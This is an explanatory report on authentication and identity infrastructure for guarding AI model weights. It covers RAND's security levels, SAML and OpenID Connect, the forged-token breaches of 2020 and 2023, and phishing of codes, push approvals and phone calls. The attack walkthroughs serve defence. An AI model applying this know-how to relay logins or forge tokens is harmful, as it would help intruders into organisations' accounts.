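# Phishing-resistant authentication and identity infrastructure for protecting AI model weights

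## What is being protected, and from whom

Phishing-resistant authentication is a login method that uses cryptography to tie the user's proof of identity to the genuine site, so that a fake site cannot reuse it. Identity infrastructure is the wider set of services that create accounts, check users, keep them logged in, and grant and remove their permissions. AI developers depend on these services partly to stop outsiders from copying the weights of their models.

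Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns over weeks or months of training. A thief would want the final set, which is saved to disk. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights deserve special protection because they concentrate everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen copy is far cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) by RAND's estimate. Besides the hardware, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and may be able to infer that from the weights.

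Whoever holds a copy also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights no longer needs to protect them from theft.

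Access control suits model weights better than most other secrets. Weights are files with a location and a list of accounts that may open them, and the largest run to terabytes, which makes copying slow and easier to notice. Research ideas are harder to protect this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion study, explains that such ideas are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

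### Where the copies sit

A developer usually has more than one copy of a model's weights. RAND considered five environments that hold them. The training cluster, a large group of linked processors, trains the model and periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage. In the research environment, staff load finished models to test them or train them further. Inference servers, the machines that produce a model's answers, run two more sets of copies, one for the developer's own staff and one for its customers. Finally, some developers let a separate organisation run the model on its own premises.

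Research teams also make local copies of the weights, backup systems make others, and training runs leave old checkpoints behind. A copy that a researcher meant to keep for an afternoon may survive for a year without the security team knowing about it. RAND cites a precedent from outside AI, in which attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment separate from the live service.

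The people who can reach these copies include the researchers and engineers who train and serve the model, and the administrators who run the storage and the cluster. Experts told RAND that people in operations, legal departments or law enforcement may also have "break glass" access, an emergency route around the normal controls that sometimes includes every relevant encryption key. RAND found this especially worrying because some of these departments have little technical training. Outside suppliers may have access as well. Training jobs, backup jobs and inference servers also do much of the daily reading and writing of weights automatically.

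### From the laptop to the checkpoint

Authentication checks who someone is, and authorisation separately checks what that person may do. If someone in marketing can log in with their own account and open the weights, authorisation has failed even though authentication worked.

Proofs of identity come in three kinds, known as factors: something the user knows (a password or PIN), something the user has (a phone or security key) and something the user is (a fingerprint or face). Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds, so a password plus a mother's maiden name does not qualify, because the user knows both. After a successful login, the system issues a session token so that the user does not have to log in again each time. The token is a piece of data, often a cookie, that the browser sends with each later request, and the session lasts as long as the token works.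 A service account belongs to a program, which cannot provide a fingerprint or use a phone, so it logs in with a stored key or token.

Suppose a researcher wants to run a new test on last week's checkpoint. Details differ between companies, but the path usually looks something like this:

1. The researcher opens a laptop and unlocks it with a PIN or a fingerprint. The laptop makes this check by itself.
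2. The browser opens the login page of the company's identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and vouches for them to other systems. The researcher supplies a password and a second factor. This is the main authentication of the day, and it leaves a session token on the laptop.
3. The laptop connects to the internal network through a VPN (an encrypted tunnel) or a gateway. The gateway relies on the identity provider's confirmation of the user, and often checks as well that the laptop is a company machine.
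4. The researcher opens a command line on the cluster. The cluster checks a cryptographic key or certificate stored on the laptop, then looks up which projects the account may use.
5. The researcher submits the test as a job. The scheduler, the program that shares out processors, checks the account's permissions and starts the job under a service account.
6. The job requests the checkpoint. The storage system compares the service account's token with its access list, and a key management system makes a similar check before it releases the decryption key. The weights load into memory.

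A person authenticates at the first two steps, and perhaps again at the fourth. Everything after that relies on tokens, keys and certificates, and at the final check the storage system may receive only the name of a service account. An intruder who copies the session token after the second step, or finds the service account's key in a forgotten file, therefore bypasses the password prompt.

### Five grades of attacker

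How much of this path needs defending depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection a system needs against attackers with the same-numbered capacity.

| Attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
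|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
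| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled senior researchers, who have far less money and hacking skill but already have access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND offers the levels as a means of calibration and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

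RAND also estimated how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. It based the estimates on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and 14 people from frontier AI companies, and on workshops where some of them debated the scores. The estimates assume the target is an average technology company with defences at about SL1. The results below show how likely the three weaker kinds of attacker are to succeed in attacks on credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let someone log in), with two attacks on software for comparison.

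| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Using credentials that someone has left exposed | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Using a first foothold to gain further access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Exploiting software that the victim has not updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
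| Finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

On these figures, an amateur with a thousand dollars has roughly even odds of tricking an employee. Only three of the 38 methods reach that band for amateurs: social engineering, exposed credentials and outdated software. The chance of breaking the login system's cryptography is at most 20 per cent for both OC1 and OC2, so weak attackers do best by logging in with somebody else's credentials.

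The percentages cover a single operation, and a well-known company faces many. If three independent attempts each had a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. This overstates the effect somewhat, because real attempts on one company face the same defences and so are not independent.

SL1 should likely thwart amateurs, although they have even odds of fooling someone at a company with SL1 defences. These estimates are compatible because RAND counted any step that directly helps an attacker towards the weights as a success, even if several more steps remain. RAND still judged SL1 insufficient for reliable security against "all but the most trivial attackers".

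The scores show roughly the middle of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed more about digital attacks than about espionage or physical break-ins, and more about weak attackers than about strong ones, which is a reason to trust this part of the table more. But its scores may be out of date, because in 2024 RAND had already marked social engineering and password cracking as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly.

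### How often intruders log in

Counts of real incidents partly support the estimates. Expel, which monitors its customers' systems for intrusions, found that identity was the main attack surface in 68.6 per cent of the incidents it handled in 2025, as IT Brief Australia reported in *Identity attacks dominate Expel's 2026 threat report* (2026). Endpoints, meaning devices such as laptops and servers, came second at 29 per cent. Sophos, another security company, found that 67 per cent of its investigations involved identity compromise, according to digiworld.news in *The battle against identity-related cyber threats in 2026*.

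Both companies sell security services and count only their own cases. Expel's incidents also include failed attacks, so the 68.6 per cent figure is not a share of successful break-ins. Controls such as MFA immediately stopped 52.3 per cent of the identity attacks that used legitimate credentials, which is evidence that even ordinary MFA is valuable.

Government figures are lower. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, found compromised accounts or credentials in 32 per cent of the critical-infrastructure incidents and 30 per cent of the government incidents it handled in 2023–24, according to the password-manager company LastPass. The agency's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025) describes criminals buying stolen usernames and passwords on the dark web in an "aggressive campaign of credential theft".

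Stolen credentials may no longer be the most common way in. The training company Adaptive Security says in *How Cyberattackers Obtain Credentials for Account Takeover* (2026) that they are not, but that they still help determine how far an attack goes. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, wrote in October 2026 that AI allows attackers to find vulnerabilities faster and exploit them at unprecedented scale, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). That would fit a shift towards software flaws. The safest reading is that misused logins play a part in between a third and two-thirds of incidents, either at the start or later. None of these samples separates out AI developers, so the rate for attempts on model weights could be quite different.

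### What the two lowest levels ask of a login

At SL1, RAND asks for little more than a competent office already has. Every device and account with sensitive access needs MFA, and a password combined with a text message or an authentication app is enough. Staff use single sign-on, where one login at the identity provider opens many systems, because each separate login method is another thing to attack. Each person has an account and a device that nobody else uses, and a log records which account opened the weights and when. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard identity products, since a home-made system is more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

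The password rules at SL1 are weak, often requiring only eight characters with a number and both upper- and lower-case letters. People often choose common passwords under such rules. RAND cites an analysis in which 54 per cent of all passwords came from a list of the ten million most common. An attacker working through that list needs to search only about 23 bits of possibilities (2²³ is roughly eight million). For SL2, RAND suggests at least 60 bits, about what ten random letters and digits provide.

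The larger change at SL2 is to the second factor. Text messages and app codes no longer suffice for what RAND calls sensitive interactions, and the user must have FIDO authentication or a hardware security key, which works only with the genuine site. Sensitive interactions cover direct access to the weights, any code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. The user must authenticate this way either for every such interaction or for any action attempted more than a short period (for example, 60 seconds) after the last authentication. The connection must come from the internal network or through a VPN, and the system records every interaction in an append-only log.

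Under SL1, a researcher's morning login could give access to the checkpoint until evening, and so could a stolen session token. Under SL2, a stolen token alone would give access to the weights for about a minute at most, after which the thief would also need the physical key. The rule is plainly designed for human users, however. An unattended training job that reads a checkpoint cannot touch a security key, so its service account needs some other protection.

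SL2 also requires that weights stay on servers and off laptops, and that decryption keys require authentication. Researchers may make copies on other servers, but the same rules apply to every copy, and the company must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search for them. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level. RAND caps the number of people with access only at SL3, a measure that also hampers outsiders who pose as employees.

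Developers do not publish which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If that guess was right, most laboratories had defences against lone professionals and were still building defences against criminal syndicates and their own staff.

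## Single sign-on: how one login opens many systems

Single sign-on moves login from each application to the identity provider. When a researcher opens the company's code store or experiment tracker, the application receives a signed statement from the identity provider that names the user. The application checks the statement and starts a session without ever handling a password.

The signature lets other systems trust the statement. The identity provider keeps a private signing key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the statement since, but the public key cannot produce new signatures.

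Two protocols carry most of these statements. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), whose current version dates from 2005, is common in business software. OpenID Connect is newer and extends OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to another.

### A SAML login

The standards body OASIS (2005) sets the rules for SAML logins through a web browser. A technical overview from OASIS works through one such login, with a time on each message:

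1. A user opens a page in an application where they have no session.
2. At 09:21:59 the application redirects the browser to the identity provider, along with a login request that has its own ID.
3. The identity provider looks for an existing session. If it finds none, it asks the user to log in.
4. At 09:22:05 the identity provider writes an assertion (SAML's name for the statement), signs it and sends it to the browser inside a hidden field of a web form.
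5. The browser submits the form to the application.
6. The application checks the signature and the contents, then creates its own session. It decides separately whether this user may see the page.

The assertion expires at 09:27:05, five minutes after issue. It names the application it is meant for, the exact address where it must be delivered and the ID of the original request. Because the assertion travels through the browser, where someone could copy it, OASIS requires the application to remember each assertion's ID until the assertion expires and to reject it if it is presented again.

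A login can also begin at the identity provider, when the user clicks a link on its menu page. The application then has no request to match the assertion against, so it can make one fewer check.

### An OpenID Connect login

In the authorization code flow, the most secure version of OpenID Connect, the signed statement never passes through the browser. The application redirects the browser to the identity provider with the application's registered ID, a return address and often a nonce, a random value used only for this login. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* requires the return address to exactly match one that the application registered beforehand, which stops an attacker from diverting the reply to another site.

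After the user logs in, the identity provider sends the browser back to the application with a code. The application's server then contacts the identity provider directly, normally proves its identity, and exchanges the code for an ID token. This token is a signed record of who issued it, which user it describes, which application it is for and when it expires. It can also record when and how the user authenticated. The specification's sample token lasts 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

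The main checks are similar in both protocols:

| Check | SAML | OpenID Connect | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Must match the identity provider's key | The same, though a direct encrypted connection to the provider can replace this check | Outsiders writing or altering a statement |
| Audience | Must name this application | Must include this application's registered ID | One application reusing a statement to enter another |
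| Expiry | The deadline must not have passed | The same | Use of an old statement |
| Link to the request | Must repeat the request's ID, if there was a request | Must repeat the nonce, if the application sent one | Someone inserting a statement from a different login |

Neither SAML nor OpenID Connect specifies how the user proves their identity to the identity provider. A correct login under either standard can therefore begin with a password the user has just typed into a fake site, so phishing resistance has to come from the identity provider's own login page.

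Applications can, however, ask for a fresh login. OpenID Connect has a max_age setting, which limits how many seconds may have passed since the user last actively authenticated. SAML has a simpler option that forces a new login. A developer could set max_age to 60 on the system that serves weights, which would come close to the re-authentication rule at SL2.

### What a company gains

A company with fifty applications can require security keys at one login page, even for applications that can't support them on their own. When someone leaves, an administrator disables one account. Investigators also have one log of who logged in to what.

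However, disabling the account only stops new logins. An ID token's expiry time does not determine how long the application's own session lasts, so a former employee may stay logged in for hours or days. SAML includes a "single logout" procedure that asks every application to end the user's session, but OASIS warns that the procedure cannot guarantee the result when the messages pass through a browser. Companies need a separate process that removes the user from each important application. The central log records only logins, so an investigator who wants to know which files someone opened also needs the application's records.

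### Forged SAML tokens in 2020

With single sign-on, anyone who holds the identity provider's private signing key can write a valid statement about any user. An application that receives one normally checks the signature but does not confirm with the identity provider that the login took place. The attacker therefore needs neither the victim's password nor their security key. The authorization code flow makes a forgery harder to insert because the application collects the token directly from the identity provider, but many services also accept tokens that callers send them.

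Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (the SVR) used this method in 2020 against American government agencies and companies. The SVR had hidden malicious code in certain versions of Orion, SolarWinds' network-management software. According to the trade magazine Redmondmag (2021), SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had used those versions, and Microsoft notified more than 40 of its customers that the attackers had targeted them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found in *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* that elsewhere the attackers guessed passwords or used badly protected administrator credentials.

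On some networks the attackers went on to steal the token-signing certificate and its private key from Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that lets an organisation run an identity provider on its own servers. They used the key to forge SAML tokens and enter the victims' Microsoft 365 accounts, which hold email and documents. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) warned that such tokens could impersonate any existing user, including highly privileged ones. MFA did not stop the attackers, because they bypassed the server that would have required a second factor. *A Golden SAML Journey*, from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, describes this as the first recorded use of the technique in a real attack, nearly three years after it was published.

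The attackers did not always need a stolen key. If they had enough privileges in a victim's cloud account, they could add their own identity provider to the list the account trusted.

Forged tokens are hard to recognise by their contents because, as MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes, the forger chooses their permissions and lifetime. CISA's early warning signs included tokens valid for 24 hours instead of the default one hour, and tokens without the expected MFA details, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers breaking into networks without SolarWinds, CISA says* (2021). A careful forger would avoid both signs by using the default lifetime and including the expected MFA details.

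Comparing the identity provider's logs with the application's is more reliable. A genuine login leaves a record in both, while a forged token leaves one only in the application's. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* recommends searching for application logins with no matching event at the identity provider. This works only if the logs still exist, and Microsoft's standard licences kept audit records for 90 days.

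CISA told affected agencies to expect to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days while they removed the intruders and rebuilt systems.

### A stolen Microsoft key in 2023

In May and June 2023, a group used a key belonging to Microsoft to break into mail accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several investigators link it to China. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

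The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of American officials and industry experts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and there were two reasons it should not have worked on government mail in 2023.

One problem was the key's age. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. The company was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them entirely that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no system to warn staff that an active key was old.

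The other reason was that consumer keys should not work on business accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing both kinds of key in a common list, at customers' request, but had not adequately updated the token-checking software to tell them apart. Business mail therefore accepted a valid signature from the wrong key. As this case shows, a valid signature alone is not enough. OpenID Connect also requires an application to match the issuer's name exactly and to use that issuer's keys.

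The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had written called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen credentials or compromised devices, and recognised the forged tokens ten days after the State Department's report. Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key, Storm-0558 tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Phishing-resistant login could help the victims only after the key stopped working.

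Nobody has publicly established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. The group had also entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

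The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based the second finding partly on controls that other large cloud companies had and Microsoft lacked. Those companies described their own systems to the Board, so the comparison may make them look better than they are, but Microsoft's errors with the 2016 key strongly support the finding even without it.

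Its recommended controls would each have helped to prevent, limit or detect the theft's effects:

- **Automatic key replacement**, for example every month. A key from 2016 would have expired long before 2023.
- **Separate keys for separate customers**, so that one theft cannot open every account.
- **Isolated key storage**, where feasible in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key.
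- **Stateful tokens**, which the provider records in a database at issue and looks up at use. A forged token would have no entry.
- **Private markers in genuine tokens**, whose absence would raise an alarm. A skilled forger might learn to copy them.
- **Logs of all access to signing keys**, kept for the key's active life and at least two years after it expires. Microsoft had no records that could show when or how the key left.

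Stateful tokens are perhaps the most direct defense against forgery, and Google has rebuilt much of its identity system around them. But the Board notes that they do not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. Those services account for much of an ordinary company's use of single sign-on, so key storage and replacement remain essential.

### Passwords left behind in applications

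An attacker can bypass single sign-on without forging anything if the application still accepts its own passwords, as many do. Staff may have created accounts during a trial, before the company connected the identity provider, and connecting it often leaves those passwords working. Administrators also tend to keep a local password in case the identity provider fails. Thieves used local logins of this kind against customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024.

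A local password bypasses the central controls. The identity provider cannot require a security key for that login, the login does not appear in the central log, and the password may still work after its owner has left the organization.

Finding these accounts starts with a list of applications, including those that individual teams bought on a company card. For each one, an administrator exports the user list, with login methods and last login dates where available, and compares it with the identity provider's list of current staff. Comparing application logins with the identity provider's logs, which CISA recommends for detecting forged SAML tokens, also helps find these accounts. An application login with no matching event at the identity provider may be a forgery, but far more often it is somebody using an old password.

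To close the gap, the administrator turns on the setting that requires single sign-on and deletes the old passwords. Even with the password box hidden, the application may still accept passwords through a "forgotten password" link or a programming interface. The best test is to try logging in with a local password, which should fail. Long-lived access keys that users created for scripts need the same review, because they often keep working after the passwords stop.

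Some suppliers offer single sign-on only in their more expensive plans, so companies may be tempted to leave minor applications outside it. That may be acceptable for a lunch-ordering service, but hardly for a tool that stores credentials for the training cluster. If a company needs an emergency local account, it should protect the account with a security key, trigger an alert every time it is used, and regularly repeat its search for other local accounts.

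### Buying or building an identity provider

RAND advises companies at SL1 to buy standard identity products. This is good advice for a small AI developer, because the rules for checking a token are long and easy to get slightly wrong. Even Microsoft, which had far more identity specialists than a start-up could hire, got one of them wrong.

Buying single sign-on as a service, however, makes the customer dependent on the supplier's security. The supplier holds signing keys that can be used to enter the customer's systems, which makes it an attractive target. Intruders have also reached customers through the support operations of Okta, a large identity supplier. The customer may also depend on the supplier for evidence of an intrusion. In 2023, Microsoft could not give victims past mailbox logs unless they had already held the premium licence. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask how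 often the supplier replaces its keys, where it stores them and which logs the price includes.

A company that runs purchased single sign-on software on its own servers keeps the signing key in-house, but the SolarWinds attackers stole keys from some victims that had this setup. Self-hosting is safer only if the company can guard the server better than a specialist supplier would. Building its own system makes sense for a company with Google's resources. Google reworked its system after a Chinese espionage campaign in 2009 and added FIDO-compliant hardware to protect it.

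A developer that buys its single sign-on service can still prevent a forged token alone from opening its weights. The storage system could also require a response from a security key that the researcher has registered directly with that system. The company would then have to register, replace and, when people leave, cancel a second set of keys, which is worth the trouble only for the few systems that hold weights. Both forgery cases involved state-linked groups, so a company still working towards SL2 or SL3 should probably disable its local passwords first.

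## Text-message codes, app codes and push approvals, and how they are defeated

After a user types a password, most identity providers ask for a second factor. Besides security keys, the common choices are a text-message code, a code from an authentication app, a tap on a phone notification, and a tap combined with a number copied from the login screen. All four hinder an intruder who has only the password. But the identity provider can't use any of them to check whether the user is looking at its genuine login page, and none counts as phishing-resistant under *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

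### Text-message codes

The identity provider texts a random code to the phone number on the user's account, and the user types it into the login page. A correct code proves that someone could read a message sent to that number in the last few minutes. NIST requires each code to have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes, and it requires the provider to disable the method after 100 wrong attempts in a row. With a million possible codes, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so attackers try to obtain the real code instead.

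Attackers can steal text-message codes by SIM swapping, which means persuading or bribing a mobile company's staff to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker controls. The victim's phone loses service, and the codes go to the attacker's phone. The attacker still needs the password and has to repeat the work for every victim. According to SecurityWeek, CISA also warns of attacks through SS7, the signalling system that phone networks use to route calls and texts.

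NIST restricts, but does not forbid, sending login codes over phone networks. An organisation that does so must offer every user another method, and should check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

### App codes

An authentication app calculates its codes on the phone, so there is no message to intercept. When the user sets up the app, it and the identity provider agree on a secret key, usually through a square barcode on the screen. After that, both can calculate the same code without contacting each other:

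code = last six digits of F(secret, ⌊t ÷ 30⌋)

Here, t is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and the brackets mean rounding down, so the second input goes up by one every 30 seconds. For example, when t is 1,000,000,000, that input is 33,333,333. F is a cryptographic function whose output nobody can predict without the secret. *RFC 6238* (M'Raihi et al., 2011) sets the default interval at 30 seconds.

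A correct app code proves that someone either holds the secret key or has just seen a code. An attacker can't get one by SIM swapping, and a code from the day before won't work. Stealing the key would work, and the identity provider has to keep a copy, so NIST requires strict limits on access to these keys. Asking the user for a code is usually much easier than stealing the key.

### Relay phishing

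In relay phishing, a fake site passes the victim's answers to the real site as the victim types them. The attack runs roughly as follows:

1. The victim follows a link, perhaps in an email about an expense report, to a copy of the company's login page. The attacker's server opens the real login page at the same time.
2. The victim enters a username and password. The server sends them straight to the real site.
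3. The real site accepts the password and asks for a code. The fake page displays the same request.
4. The victim reads the code from a text message or app and types it in. The server passes it on at once.
5. The real site receives a correct, unused code and issues a session token. The token goes to the attacker's server, because that is where the login came from.

The 30-second limit protects against someone who finds an old code, but not against a relay, which needs only a second or two. The limit is also longer in practice, because NIST tells sites to allow for inaccurate clocks and the time it takes to type the code. A limit short enough to stop a relay would also lock out slow typists.

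The rule that each code works only once does not help either. NIST says a site may warn the user when the same code arrives twice, but in a relay the real site receives it only once, from the attacker. The relay works because the six digits carry no information about which site the user typed them into.

Attackers can rent a relay instead of building one. Okta found a rented service, VoidProxy, that criminals had used against Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts since at least January 2025. It captures passwords, codes and session cookies in real time. *EvilProxy phishing campaign leverages convincing impersonations of enterprise applications* (Lopez, 2025) describes a high-volume campaign that used another rented toolkit and sent emails imitating business tools such as SAP Concur and DocuSign.

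### Push approvals and the Uber breach

Push approval replaces the code with a button. After the user enters a password, the identity provider sends a notification to an app on the user's phone, and the user presses "approve". This proves that someone with the phone pressed the button, but not that the same person typed the password.

An attacker who has the password can therefore trigger a notification at any time, from anywhere, and the user can let the attacker in with one tap. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes MFA fatigue, in which attackers send hundreds of prompts in a short period. Some users approve one by accident, to make the prompts stop, or because they assume that one of them must be genuine.

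Uber suffered such an attack in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The attacker could not get in until the contractor eventually accepted one.

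From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts, and through them gained elevated permissions in tools including Slack and Google's office software. The attacker downloaded some Slack messages and information from a finance tool, and posted a message to the whole company. When Uber published this account, four days after first announcing the incident, it was still investigating and had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems behind its apps or its databases of sensitive user information.

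Sending repeated prompts raises an attacker's chance of getting one approved. If a user approves each prompt independently with probability p, the chance of at least one approval in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2 per cent, for illustration, a single prompt would almost always fail, but the chance of at least one approval in 50 prompts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

A user's responses to repeated prompts are not independent. Growing annoyance may make the user more likely to approve the fortieth prompt than the first, while a user who becomes suspicious and calls the security team reduces the attacker's chance of success to almost nothing. Uber did not publish the number of prompts, so nobody can fit the formula to its case.

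### What number matching and limits change

With number matching, the user approves a login by typing the number shown on the login screen into the app. In a fatigue attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, which the user cannot see, so a user worn down by repeated prompts can no longer approve one just to make them stop. CISA recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant MFA.

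Some apps have shown the user a short list of numbers to choose from. With three numbers, a random tap is right a third of the time. NIST does not accept such lists as sufficient. It has also stopped accepting systems that display a number on both the login screen and the phone and ask the user to confirm that they match, because many people approve without comparing.

NIST also advises a reasonable limit on how many notifications the system sends after the last successful login. In the illustration above, a limit of five prompts would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 64 per cent to about 10 per cent. However, an attacker with 20 employees' passwords could send five prompts to each, with about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds. A limit on each account therefore works best alongside an alert based on the total number of refused prompts across the company.

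CISA recommends investigating denied prompts. Even one suggests that someone else has the user's password, because the system normally sends a prompt only after someone has entered the correct password. The contractor's early refusals at Uber were evidence of this, and a quick password reset could have ended the attack.

Instead of relying on fatigue, attackers can also send a prompt when the victim expects one. In May 2025, Okta observed a group targeting cryptocurrency companies with a fake login page that collected a password and then appeared to be loading. Meanwhile, a human operator typed the password into the real page, which sent the victim a push notification that they were expecting because they had just tried to log in. If half of users approve a well-timed prompt, it is as likely to succeed as about 34 unexpected prompts with a 2 per cent chance of approval each. Number matching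 would have obstructed this attack because the fake page did not show the victim a number. Later phishing kits (ready-made software for running fake login pages) added a step that shows it.

### Fake pages guided by telephone

Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) examined kits made for voice phishing, or vishing, in which the attacker phones the victim. The caller first learns employees' names, the applications they use and the number of the company's IT support line. The caller then phones an employee, spoofing the support number, and gives them a reason to visit a fake login page.

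When the employee enters a password, the attackers try it on the real site to see which second factor the site requests. They then change the page in the employee's browser to match. If the real site sends a push notification, the fake page displays a notice about it while the caller tells the employee to expect it. If the site uses number matching, the caller tells the employee which number to enter. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a panel that could adapt in the same way to text codes, app codes or number matching during a call.

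Employees are often trained to refuse any prompt they did not start. These attacks make that training less effective, because the employee believes they started the prompt and a caller posing as a helpful colleague has explained each step. Number matching also fails if the employee trusts the caller and enters the number the caller reads out.

By mid-2026, criminals had divided the work of voice phishing between several people. Diallo (2026) analysed a rented system called Work Panel in *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation*. The caller looks up employees in a commercial contact database and talks to them, but cannot see the passwords they give away. A manager watches the victims' browsers and chooses each page they see from a fixed menu, which includes a page for number matching. The person who runs the system can create a branded copy of another company's login page within minutes.

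Callers never see the passwords, so they cannot sell them to a competitor, and the gang can easily replace them. The managers recruit callers openly online and pay them for each successful capture. Diallo, who works at Okta, thinks the developer probably built the panel with substantial help from AI, judging by its design, but the design is weak evidence because a human could produce the same look.

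### The data thefts linked to ShinyHunters

In January 2026, several groups used this kind of call to enter companies' single sign-on accounts, steal data and demand money. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, linked the activity to extortion under the name ShinyHunters, a criminal group. Callers posed as IT staff and told employees that they needed to update their MFA settings (The Hacker News, 2026). After logging in, the attackers often registered their own device as a second factor. They then copied files and internal messages from cloud services.

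Silent Push's *Special Alert* reported more than 100 targeted organisations, not all of which were necessarily breached. ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, according to Apostol's *Okta SSO Accounts Targeted in Vishing Campaign* (2026). Mandiant tracked several clusters separately, partly because some of the attackers might have been imitating the group. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* matches one of those clusters, UNC6671, to the group that Okta says used Work Panel.

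Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) attributes the intrusions to social engineering. The attackers needed no flaw in the identity providers' software, because the companies' systems accepted the stolen passwords and approvals as designed. Single sign-on then made each successful call more useful to the attackers. In one of two intrusions that Obsidian Security investigated, the attacker quickly went through the applications the account could open, apparently looking for the most valuable data. At an AI developer, those applications might include the code store, the experiment tracker and internal documents about where the weights are kept.

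The calls continued through 2026. In November, one group whose victims had appeared on the ShinyHunters leak site moved to a new one, INCEPTION, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks had counted more than 70 fake "legal"-themed web addresses since October, each made for a particular target. The group's kit captures codes and obtains push approvals but is not designed to defeat passkeys.

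AI may also make phishing calls cheaper. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) described a kit whose AI voice agents pose as Apple support and ask owners of stolen devices for live login codes. The kit targets consumers, but similar software could let one criminal call hundreds of employees at once.

### Why weak MFA is still worth having

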